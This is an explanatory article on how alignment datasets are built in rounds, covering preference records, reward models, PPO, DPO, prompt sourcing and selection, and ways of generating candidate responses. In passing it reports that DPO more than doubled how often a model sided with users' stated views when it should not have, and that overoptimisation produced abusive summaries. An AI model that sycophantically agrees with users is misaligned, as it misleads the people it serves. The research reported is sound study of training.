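# How alignment training datasets are built in rounds from prompts, responses and evaluator signals

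## What an alignment dataset contains and how a model learns from it

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Alignment training comes afterwards and aims to make the model helpful, honest and safe. Much of it uses datasets of prompts, responses and judgments. A prompt is the input the model must answer, either a single request or the whole conversation so far. A response is a complete answer to the prompt, written by a model or a person. The judgments come from an evaluator, which can be a person, another model or an automatic check.

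### One record

The most common kind of record holds two responses to the same prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about a student's late assignment. The version below shortens the example's text and adds a made-up score and metadata in the format of NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, an open dataset with 40,476 human comparisons.

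| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | My professor has emailed to ask for an assignment I haven't handed in. How should I reply? |
| Response 1 | Apologise politely and give a short explanation, for example: "Dear Professor, I am sorry for the delay. I ran into unexpected problems and will submit the work by Friday." |
| Response 2 | Say you were busy. Professors have to put up with it. |
| Label | −2 (response 1 is better) |
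| Metadata | Domain: general. Language: English. Individual scores from three annotators: −2, −3, −1, each with a one-sentence reason |

The label runs from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with 0 for a tie. Most training methods need only the prompt and a preference pair, which consists of the better response, called "chosen", and the worse one, called "rejected".

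The "chosen" response in a pair is the one judged better than the alternative, but it may still be wrong. One HelpSteer 3 prompt asks for a small JavaScript program that scrambles a sentence in three steps, the last of which inserts the first letter of each word between its other letters. All three annotators preferred response 1, and response 2 skips the last step entirely. In separate written feedback on response 1, one annotator found that the program inserts the wrong letter, while another called the code fully correct and blamed an ambiguity in the prompt. Response 1 is the chosen response either way, because it came closer. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods, Lambert notes that a model can still learn from the comparison when every response to a prompt is wrong. But this becomes a problem if someone splits up the pairs and treats each chosen response as good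 in itself. In *Dataset formats and types*, the guide to a widely used training library, Hugging Face tells developers to check the absolute quality of the responses before doing that.

### Three kinds of data

Alignment training uses more than pairs. The clearest account is of InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built three datasets for it, with about 40 contractors as labellers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

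| Kind of data | What one record holds | Training prompts | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A prompt and a response that a labeller wrote | 12,725 | The first instruction-following model |
| Comparisons | A prompt and four to nine model responses, which a labeller ranked | 33,207 | A model that scores responses |
| Prompts alone | A prompt | 31,144 | The final model, which writes its own responses during training |

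These sizes count prompts. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the comparison data held about ten times as many pairs as prompts. The count of 12,725 overstates the variety of the demonstrations, because labellers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made multiple records from it by sampling different sets of examples. The prompts without responses had no human labels.

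Labellers also rated the quality of the models' outputs from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a response invented facts or gave harmful advice. Zeng and colleagues' tutorial from October 2026 still describes the standard process with the same three types of dataset (demonstration, preference and prompt).

InstructGPT's recipe took five years to develop. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which clip was better. They fitted a scoring model to the answers while training the game-playing or robot-controlling system to earn high scores from it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler,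 Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Labellers picked the best of four continuations. Five thousand choices were enough to change the style of the writing, but 60,000 choices about summaries produced models that mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked only on summaries, supervised their labellers much more closely and released 64,832 comparisons. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. InstructGPT then applied the same steps to the wide range of requests from OpenAI's customers.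 On those prompts, labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### Learning from demonstrations

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. The model is therefore a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. All the training methods below change these probabilities.

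Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest method, adjusts the model to make the responses in the demonstration data more probable, which amounts to minimising $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the records. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that this measure does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from harmless choices between synonyms. InstructGPT also shows a gap between imitation and quality. Its SFT models began to get worse at predicting held-out demonstrations after one pass through the training data, but further passes still improved the ratings people gave their answers.

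Comparisons measure quality more directly, and people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Comparisons are also more consistent than absolute scores. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores.

### Turning comparisons into a score

To learn from comparisons, developers usually train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and gives back a single number. The link between the numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how paired choices come about:

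$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an evaluator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The score of a response is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues noted that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

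Suppose the reward model scores the polite reply to the professor at 1.2 and the rude one at 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers the polite reply is 73%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. Only differences in score between responses to the same prompt matter, so a score on its own has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

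Training fits the reward model to the recorded choices by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset, and the logarithm is natural. If the evaluator chose the polite reply, the loss on that record is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the evaluator chose the rude one, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training changes the two scores much more. When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 whichever reply the evaluator chose.

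The reward model normally starts as a copy of a language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number in place of token probabilities. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because a response ranked among nine appears in eight different pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts near-certainty when two scores are far apart, but people sometimes misread or misclick even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which caps any prediction at 95%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who produced their training data about 72% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

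### Training the policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers can improve the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to the prompts in the third dataset, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in this line of work usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

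The first part is the average score of the responses that the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, gives to prompts from the dataset, here a set of prompts alone. The second part is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model from which training started. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance moved:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y p_y \log \frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

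The sum runs over all possible responses to the prompt; $p_y$ is the probability of response $y$ under the policy in training, and $q_y$ is its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If only two responses were possible and training moved the policy from the reference's 50–50 split to 80–20, the divergence would be about 0.19. The positive number $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

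Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. A weak penalty can lead to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* shows a garbled, abusive summary produced this way.

How much $\beta$ matters is easy to see, because the objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

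$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the two replies to the professor again, with scores 1.2 and 0.2, and suppose they are the only possible responses and the reference policy gives each 50%. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives the polite reply 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ the figure is 88%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is above 99.9%. For real language $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to work out, which is why the older methods rely on reinforcement learning to approach the solution.

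### Training on pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that it expresses the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains goes straight into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of the ideal one:

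$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log g_w - \beta \log g_l\big)\big]$$

Here $g_w$ is the probability that the policy now gives the chosen response, divided by the probability that the reference policy gives it, and $g_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected response. At the start of training the two policies are normally the same model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. To reach the 73% of the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Spread evenly over a response of 200 tokens, that is roughly 5% per token. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get the most weight in each update.

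The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses and falls as that gap widens, so the chosen response need not become more probable. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the gap in practice usually widens because the rejected response becomes less probable. The model therefore learns only what the record contains, which is that one response was preferred to the other.

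### Whose responses, and the cycle

Reinforcement learning with a reward model generates new responses during training, while DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of pairs, which can come from any source. Data is on-policy if the responses come from the model in training or a recent version of it. Off-policy data comes from other sources, such as a different model, a human writer or an old public dataset. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly refers to data from the latest state of the policy. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models.

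Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the pairs would come from the reference policy. For public datasets whose original model is unavailable, they suggested first training a reference policy on the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch between the policy and the data. Developers can also address the mismatch by collecting new data from the new model. Ouyang and colleagues said developers could repeat the comparison and reinforcement learning steps continuously, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from its SFT models and only some from later policies. A round is one pass through the following cycle.

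1. Developers assemble prompts that represent what they want the model to handle.
2. The current policy, sometimes alongside other models or human writers, produces one or more responses to each prompt.
3. Evaluators score, rank or compare the responses.
4. Developers convert those judgments into training examples, such as preference pairs.
5. Training on the examples, either directly or through a reward model, produces a new model, which supplies the responses for the next round.

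## Choosing the prompts

Each training objective in the previous section is an average over prompts. If a third of the prompts ask for mathematics, roughly a third of the training is on mathematics, and the model gets no direct feedback on situations that no prompt covers. Lambert writes that prompts "dictate the training distribution of topics" and lists prompt writing among the main jobs human contributors still do.

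Training can change the model's behaviour beyond those topics. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports a search for brand recommendations in the 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Across 26 product categories, only three chosen responses named the brand that the model came to favour. Training on the pairs still changed the model's tastes, even in categories without brands. When asked to choose a sauce, the 7-billion-parameter version picked pesto 5% of the time before alignment training, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The search could not rule out indirect associations elsewhere in the data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO also more than doubled how often the same model sided with users' stated views when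 it should not have.

### Where prompts come from

Developers have four main sources of prompts, and each gives a skewed picture of what people need from a model.

| Source | Tends to over-represent | Tends to under-represent |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of real use | Common requests and the habits of whoever uses the service | Rare but important cases, and tasks that users have given up on |
| Prompts written by annotators | Clear, self-contained requests on topics that come to mind easily | Vague requests, long documents, typing errors and wandering conversations |
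| Public collections | Exam-style tasks with short answers | Open-ended writing and advice |
| Prompts generated by models | Typical, well-formed questions | Odd requests and problems beyond the generator's own ability |

InstructGPT shows why developers combine sources of prompts. Few customers sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, because it did not follow them well, so labellers had to write the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, and others were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access. Labellers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 demonstration prompts. Once customers could try an early version of InstructGPT, their requests made up 26,584 of the 33,207 comparison prompts and all the prompts for reinforcement learning.

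The customers' requests differed greatly from the public collections of the time. About 57% of the requests were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. Collections such as Google's FLAN consisted mainly of classic language-processing tasks, which have short answers that a program can check. But the logs were also biased toward English, which was the language of about 96% of InstructGPT's prompts.

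Many open projects use WildChat, a log of about a million conversations. Wenting Zhao and colleagues collected it by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats. They hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, which probably drew more technical users than a general service would. WildChat also contains many messages that aren't useful for training a text model. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing or thinning out simple greetings and requests for images, a change the developers thought improved the model's behaviour.

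Models can also write prompts at very low cost. Self-Instruct, published by Yizhong Wang and colleagues in 2022, starts with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. At each step, a program shows the model eight tasks from the pool and asks for new ones. It discards any new task whose wording overlaps too much with an existing one and adds the rest to the pool, which grew to about 52,000 tasks. The filter removes near copies, but it would keep fifty requests for a healthy recipe if they were worded differently enough.

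Magpie, a method that Zhangchen Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates prompts without any starting tasks. Chat models learn from text in which special markers show where each turn begins. If a developer gives such a model only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model continues with a plausible user request. The developer then sends that request back to the model to get a response. The resulting prompts reflect the kinds of user requests the model has learned to predict.

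*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compares its own 8-billion-parameter model with a model of the same size trained on Magpie data. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 general prompts with reference answers. The Magpie model's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 49.0%, against 34.5% for Tülu 3. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, the Magpie model scored 13.9 and Tülu 3 scored 82.4. The models were also trained on different responses and with different methods, so the prompts explain only part of the gap.

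The Tülu 3 researchers generated prompts using about 250,000 personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. They gave a model one persona together with a task, such as writing a coding problem. A nurse persona and a chess coach persona lead to different problems, so the prompts are less repetitive.

### Cleaning and mixing an open prompt pool

Tülu 3 is Ai2's open recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 into an assistant. The researchers started with more than 23 million candidate prompts, nearly 22 million of them from one mathematics collection, and ended with 939,344 examples for SFT. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, reuses much of the recipe on Ai2's own base model. The larger Olmo 3.1 Instruct, released in December, follows the same recipe as Olmo 3 (Ai2, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Ai2's latest small models are base models (Ai2, *Introducing Olmicro*, November 2026), so Olmo 3 remains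 the more useful example here.

**Consent and privacy.** Lambert and colleagues accepted only datasets with clear licences and traced the parts of mixed collections to their original sources. They excluded ShareGPT, a popular set of conversations with ChatGPT, because the users had not agreed to let anyone train models on their chats. They also removed ShareGPT prompts from other collections, including UltraFeedback, a set of more than 60,000 prompts with four model responses each. Chat logs can also contain personal details, which OpenAI filtered out of InstructGPT's training prompts.

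**Duplicates.** OpenAI also removed prompts that shared a long opening passage and kept no more than 200 from any one customer. Repeated prompts add less than their number suggests. When Lambert and colleagues built several preference pairs from each UltraFeedback prompt, the dataset grew from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs, but the trained model scored about the same. Adding new prompts improved results. Olmo 3's developers, however, deliberately repeat prompts in demonstrations of long reasoning. They keep up to 16 different solutions to each problem from one mathematics collection, so the 752,997 examples from that collection cover only about 50,000 problems.

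A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions will score too well on that benchmark. The Tülu 3 software checks for this by dividing every benchmark question into overlapping runs of eight tokens and searching the training prompts for them. If one prompt contains at least half of a question's runs, the software counts a match. When more than 2% of a benchmark's questions had a match in a dataset, the researchers removed either the matching prompts or the whole dataset. One public coding dataset matched roughly 70% of the questions in HumanEval, a standard programming test. Olmo 3's developers kept the method but excluded stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, which had caused false matches. A search for exact wording will still miss rephrased questions.

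**Balance between skills.** The table groups the published counts by skill. Olmo 3 Think is the version that reasons at length before it answers.

| Skill | Tülu 3, SFT | Olmo 3 Think, SFT | Olmo 3 Think, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 38% | 10% |
| Code | 15% | 30% | 12% |
| Science | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| Precise instructions | 3% | 16% | 11% |
| General conversation | 12% | 4% | 21% |
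| Safety, including prompts that try to provoke harmful answers | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| Multilingual | 11% | 4% | 2% |
| Other and mixed collections | 10% | under 1% | 27% |
| Total examples | 939,344 | 2,268,468 | 200,000 |

The right balance of prompts depends on what the model is for. Olmo 3 Instruct answers without long reasoning, and its SFT data has 302,406 WildChat examples out of about 2.1 million, according to counts reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). The SFT data for the Think version has 83,054.

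To set the balance, Olmo 3's developers trained a series of small test models. They started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one other source at a time. According to *Olmo 3*, adding WildChat and the volunteer-written OpenAssistant prompts raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 38.5 but lowered the HumanEval coding score from 35.4 to 28.7. Persona-based prompts with precise instructions raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered the coding score to 25.0. Almost every source improved at least one skill, so the final mix contains some of each. The Tülu 3 researchers instead removed sources. Without WildChat, their model became slightly worse at most things and clearly worse on AlpacaEval. Without the persona prompts, it became worse at mathematics, coding and following precise instructions, the skills for which they had written those prompts.

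### Selecting by difficulty

Even a clean and balanced pool contains many prompts that barely improve a particular model. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, asked whether a prompt's difficulty predicts how useful it is for training. They had a model write 10 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored the responses with a reward model, and treated prompts with low mean scores as hard. To train the model, they sampled five responses per prompt, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and ran DPO on the pairs.

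They then compared the hardest quarter of the prompts with an equal number drawn at random from the rest. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and those for the easier prompts are averages of three draws.

| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT version) | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
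| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Hard prompts helped every model, but they helped the Tülu 3 model about half as much as easier ones did. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the strongest of the three at the start, gained about equally from both. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can make better use of hard prompts, although three models is a small sample.

On AlpacaEval 2, training the Tülu 3 model on only the easiest 30% of prompts gave a win rate of 38.9, compared with 34.4 for the full set and 33.5 for a random 30%. Mistral's score rose from 29.2 with the full set to 31.4 with the easiest 30%. Gains were similar with two other reward models. The researchers tried keeping between 10% and 50% of the prompts and chose 30% because it scored best on AlpacaEval 2, so the gain on that benchmark is probably somewhat overstated. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more demanding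 requests, the Tülu 3 model's win rate rose only from 38.8 to 40.1.

Xiao and colleagues think the model's own ability limits the results on hard prompts. They tested whether the results were weak because even the best of five responses was poor, but sampling 20 responses for the hardest prompts did not help. Taking the chosen responses from the much larger Llama 3 70B Instruct did not help either, as it left the win rate at 34.4 in one setting and lowered it to 26.1 in another. Training on easy prompts first and hard ones later also brought no improvement.

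A prompt's mean score could be low because the reward model gives low scores to that whole type of request, however well the model answers it, since only differences between scores for the same prompt have a fixed meaning. There is some evidence that the mean also reflects difficulty. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings put prompts in the same quarter more than 85% of the time on a sample of 800, and a second reward model ranked the prompts similarly (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). But GPT-4o and the two reward models could share a bias.

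### Selecting by disagreement between responses

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, ranked prompts by how much the quality of the responses varies. For a prompt $x$, they define the preference variance as

$$\mathrm{PVar}[x] = \mathrm{Var}_{\,y_i,\,y_j\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)\big]$$

Here the policy $\pi$ generates two responses, $y_i$ and $y_j$, and the expression in square brackets is the Bradley-Terry probability that an evaluator prefers $y_i$. Swapping the two responses turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.1, so the average over all ordered pairs is always 0.5. The variance is therefore the average squared distance from 0.5. It ranges from 0, when every probability is 0.5, to 0.25, when every probability is 0 or 1. The researchers sampled five responses per prompt and took the scores from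 a separate reward model. Because the formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, it doesn't require scores to be comparable across prompts.

Their paper gives two example prompts, and the scores used here are invented. Suppose a model writes three responses to "Are you an AI assistant?" All three say yes in slightly different words and score 2. Every comparison has a probability of 0.5, so the preference variance is 0. An evaluator forced to choose between responses A and B would pick each equally often. DPO makes A more probable relative to B when A is chosen and less probable by the same amount when B is chosen, so the two effects cancel on average. If the dataset records only one of these choices, training still changes the model, but in an arbitrary direction.

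Now suppose the model answers "How to hack a computer?" with two sensible refusals that score 2 and one set of harmful instructions that scores −2. The evaluator is still equally likely to prefer either refusal over the other, but it prefers a refusal to the instructions with probability $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$, which is 0.48 away from 0.5. The squared distance is 0.23 for two of the three pairs and 0 for the other, so the preference variance is about 0.15. Training on these comparisons makes the harmful answer less probable relative to the refusals.

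Guo and colleagues proved that the size of a prompt's average DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. The constant depends on $\beta$, the length of the responses and the model. The limit matters mainly for prompts with a variance close to zero, because a variance 100 times smaller lowers the limit by a factor of only about 4.6. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a large update is a good one. A reward model that strongly prefers the wrong responses would produce high variance too.

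In the experiments, the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance beat a random half in all four combinations of two models and two datasets. The gains in length-controlled win rate ranged from 0.2 points, for Mistral on UltraFeedback, to 3.4 points, for Mistral on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. Preference variance also beat a simpler measure, the largest gap in score between any two responses, in all six tests across two datasets and three sizes of reward model.

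Guo and colleagues also trained a Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model on only the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts, this time with the dataset's original responses and labels. It reached a win rate of 34.3, compared with 32.5 for the full dataset and 24.8 before training. They put the standard error of their scores at 1 to 2 points, so the 1.8-point gap could be chance, and it is safer to conclude that a tenth of the prompts did about as well as all of them. They also call the labels human, but UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI judge, so the experiment is weaker evidence about saving human effort than they suggest.

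### Whether the two findings agree

Both studies found that a well-chosen subset of UltraFeedback can match or beat the full dataset, but their selection rules would keep different prompts. Four imaginary prompts with three responses each illustrate the difference.

| Scores of the three responses | Mean | Preference variance | Selection by easiness | Selection by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
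| 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0 | Keep | Drop |
| 2, 2, −2 | 0.7 | 0.15 | Probably keep | Keep |
| 2, −2, −2 | −0.7 | 0.15 | Probably drop | Keep |
| −2, −2, −2 | −2.0 | 0 | Drop | Drop |

The two rules lead to the same choice for prompts on which the model always fails, but to different choices for prompts it always answers well and for hard prompts on which it occasionally succeeds. Neither study tested the rules against each other. The closest comparison is Mistral on UltraFeedback, where both teams used the same reward model. Easier prompts beat the hardest quarter by 2.7 points there, while high-variance prompts beat random ones by 0.2. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, difficulty had almost no effect, while choosing high-variance prompts gained 1.3 to 2.6 points. The teams used different training settings and compared different fractions of the data, so these figures do not establish which rule is better,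 but they suggest that the answer depends on the model.

Selecting prompts by easiness is the riskier of the two methods for hard tasks, because it discards 70% of the prompts in the dataset, and by design these are the ones the model handles worst. The loss would barely affect scores on AlpacaEval 2, where most prompts are everyday requests. The small gain on Arena-Hard is reassuring, but Xiao and colleagues did not test mathematics or code with checkable answers, or report which subjects the easiest prompts leave out. A developer who has balanced the pool by skill could undo that balance by deleting the hardest prompts across the whole pool. Ranking prompts within each skill would avoid this.

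### Changing the pool as the model changes

Difficulty and preference variance both describe a prompt in relation to a particular model. Difficulty carries over only partly between models. Xiao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.68 between two models' difficulty rankings, and the same must apply to earlier and later versions of one model. A second theorem from Guo and colleagues covers preference variance that is measured once, before training. In this case, the limit on the size of the update gains an error term that grows as the policy moves away from the version that generated the sampled responses. A selection made before the first round therefore becomes less reliable with every round.

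Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage checks prompts continuously during training. It uses about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The current model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the software drops the group if all of them receive the same reward. *Olmo 3* explains that such a group contributes nothing to the update. The software then draws more prompts to keep each batch full. A mathematics problem that the model never solves has no effect early in training, but it stays in the pool and starts to affect updates once the model solves it some of the time. It stops affecting them if the model comes to solve it every time.

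Developers can also add new prompts between stages. Lambert and colleagues compared DPO on 100,000 prompts already seen during SFT with DPO on unused prompts from the same sources. Training on the unused prompts worked slightly better, and training on a mixture of both worked better still. This is a reason to hold some prompts back at the start of a project with several rounds, and to re-score the hard ones in each round before deciding to leave them out.

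## Generating the candidate responses

Once developers have chosen the prompts, they need at least two responses to each one for an evaluator to compare. The responses must differ enough in quality for the evaluator to notice, because a choice between near-copies is nearly random. They should also resemble what the policy would write. If the policy would almost never write either response, training it to prefer one may barely affect the answers it does write. Lambert notes that models differ in their writing patterns, which makes data from a closely related model more dependable for training.

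It is hard to collect responses that are typical of one model and also differ in quality. Ten answers from the same model are all typical of it but may be very similar. Using ten different models adds variety, but some of the differences have nothing to do with quality.

### Sampling one model several times

The simplest method is to give the policy the same prompt several times. Its answers differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability $p_i$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

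$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, 0.5 sharpens them to 94% and 6%, and 2 flattens them to 67% and 33%. Near 0, the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), so repeated samples are identical. A high temperature gives more variety, but a long response then contains many unlikely tokens and may stop making sense.

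Drawing more samples per prompt raises the chance of a useful contrast between responses. If the policy answers a prompt acceptably with probability $q$, the chance that $n$ independent samples include both an acceptable and an unacceptable answer is $1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$.

| Chance that one answer is acceptable | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 20% | 32% | 67% | 83% |
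| 2% | 4% | 10% | 15% |

The compute needed grows in proportion to the number of samples, and extra samples do little for prompts the model almost always fails. To remove prompts that were too easy for reinforcement learning, *Olmo 3* drew eight responses per prompt at temperature 1 and dropped any prompt the 7-billion-parameter model solved more than 62.5% of the time.

### Drawing on a pool of models

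UltraFeedback, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues released in 2023, gets varied responses by using a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to open models with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, the researchers picked four models at random and took one response from each, so most sets mixed strong and weak answers. Tülu 3 applied this approach to 271,000 prompts using newer models, some with more than 70 billion parameters.

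A pool of models can supply better answers than any the policy would write. But many of those answers are off-policy, and developers have to run every model in the pool and pay for a judge to sort the results. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put the cost of GPT-4o's judgments for Tülu 3 at about $10,000.

### Making one response better or worse on purpose

Developers can also deliberately make the responses differ, for example by giving the same model different instructions. Cui and colleagues added a short instruction to each UltraFeedback request, stressing a quality such as honesty or helpfulness. In 2023, Kevin Yang and colleagues used a method called RLCD, in which they asked one model for two responses, one that followed a principle and one that broke it. They labelled the first response "chosen" without having a judge compare the two.

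Developers can use precise instructions to create pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Lambert gives the example of a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. The developer asks a model for the poem once with the rule and once without it. The first poem becomes the chosen response and the second becomes the rejected one. The stored prompt must include the rule, or the pair would teach the model to start sentences with g even when no one asked for that. A program can check that only the chosen poem obeys the rule. In mathematics, developers can similarly pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

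Another option is to edit the model's answer. For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta let annotators improve the response they preferred, which gave a ranking with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. An edited answer stays close to the original wording, so most of the difference between the two is the correction. Human editing is slow, though, so some developers have a stronger model make the revisions.

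### Delta learning

Geng and colleagues removed the judge and the strong models. In delta learning, a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses. They hypothesize that this difference can improve a model even when the chosen responses are no better than its own.

A small formatting experiment illustrates this. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, while pairs with three headings on each side left it close to the original average, at 6.1. The model had learned to use more headings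 rather than to use three, and the data contained no signal for when to stop.

General quality showed the same pattern, though the effect was much smaller. The researchers paired Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers to 50,000 prompts with answers from a related 3-billion-parameter model. Training the 8B model with DPO to prefer its own answers raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on those answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

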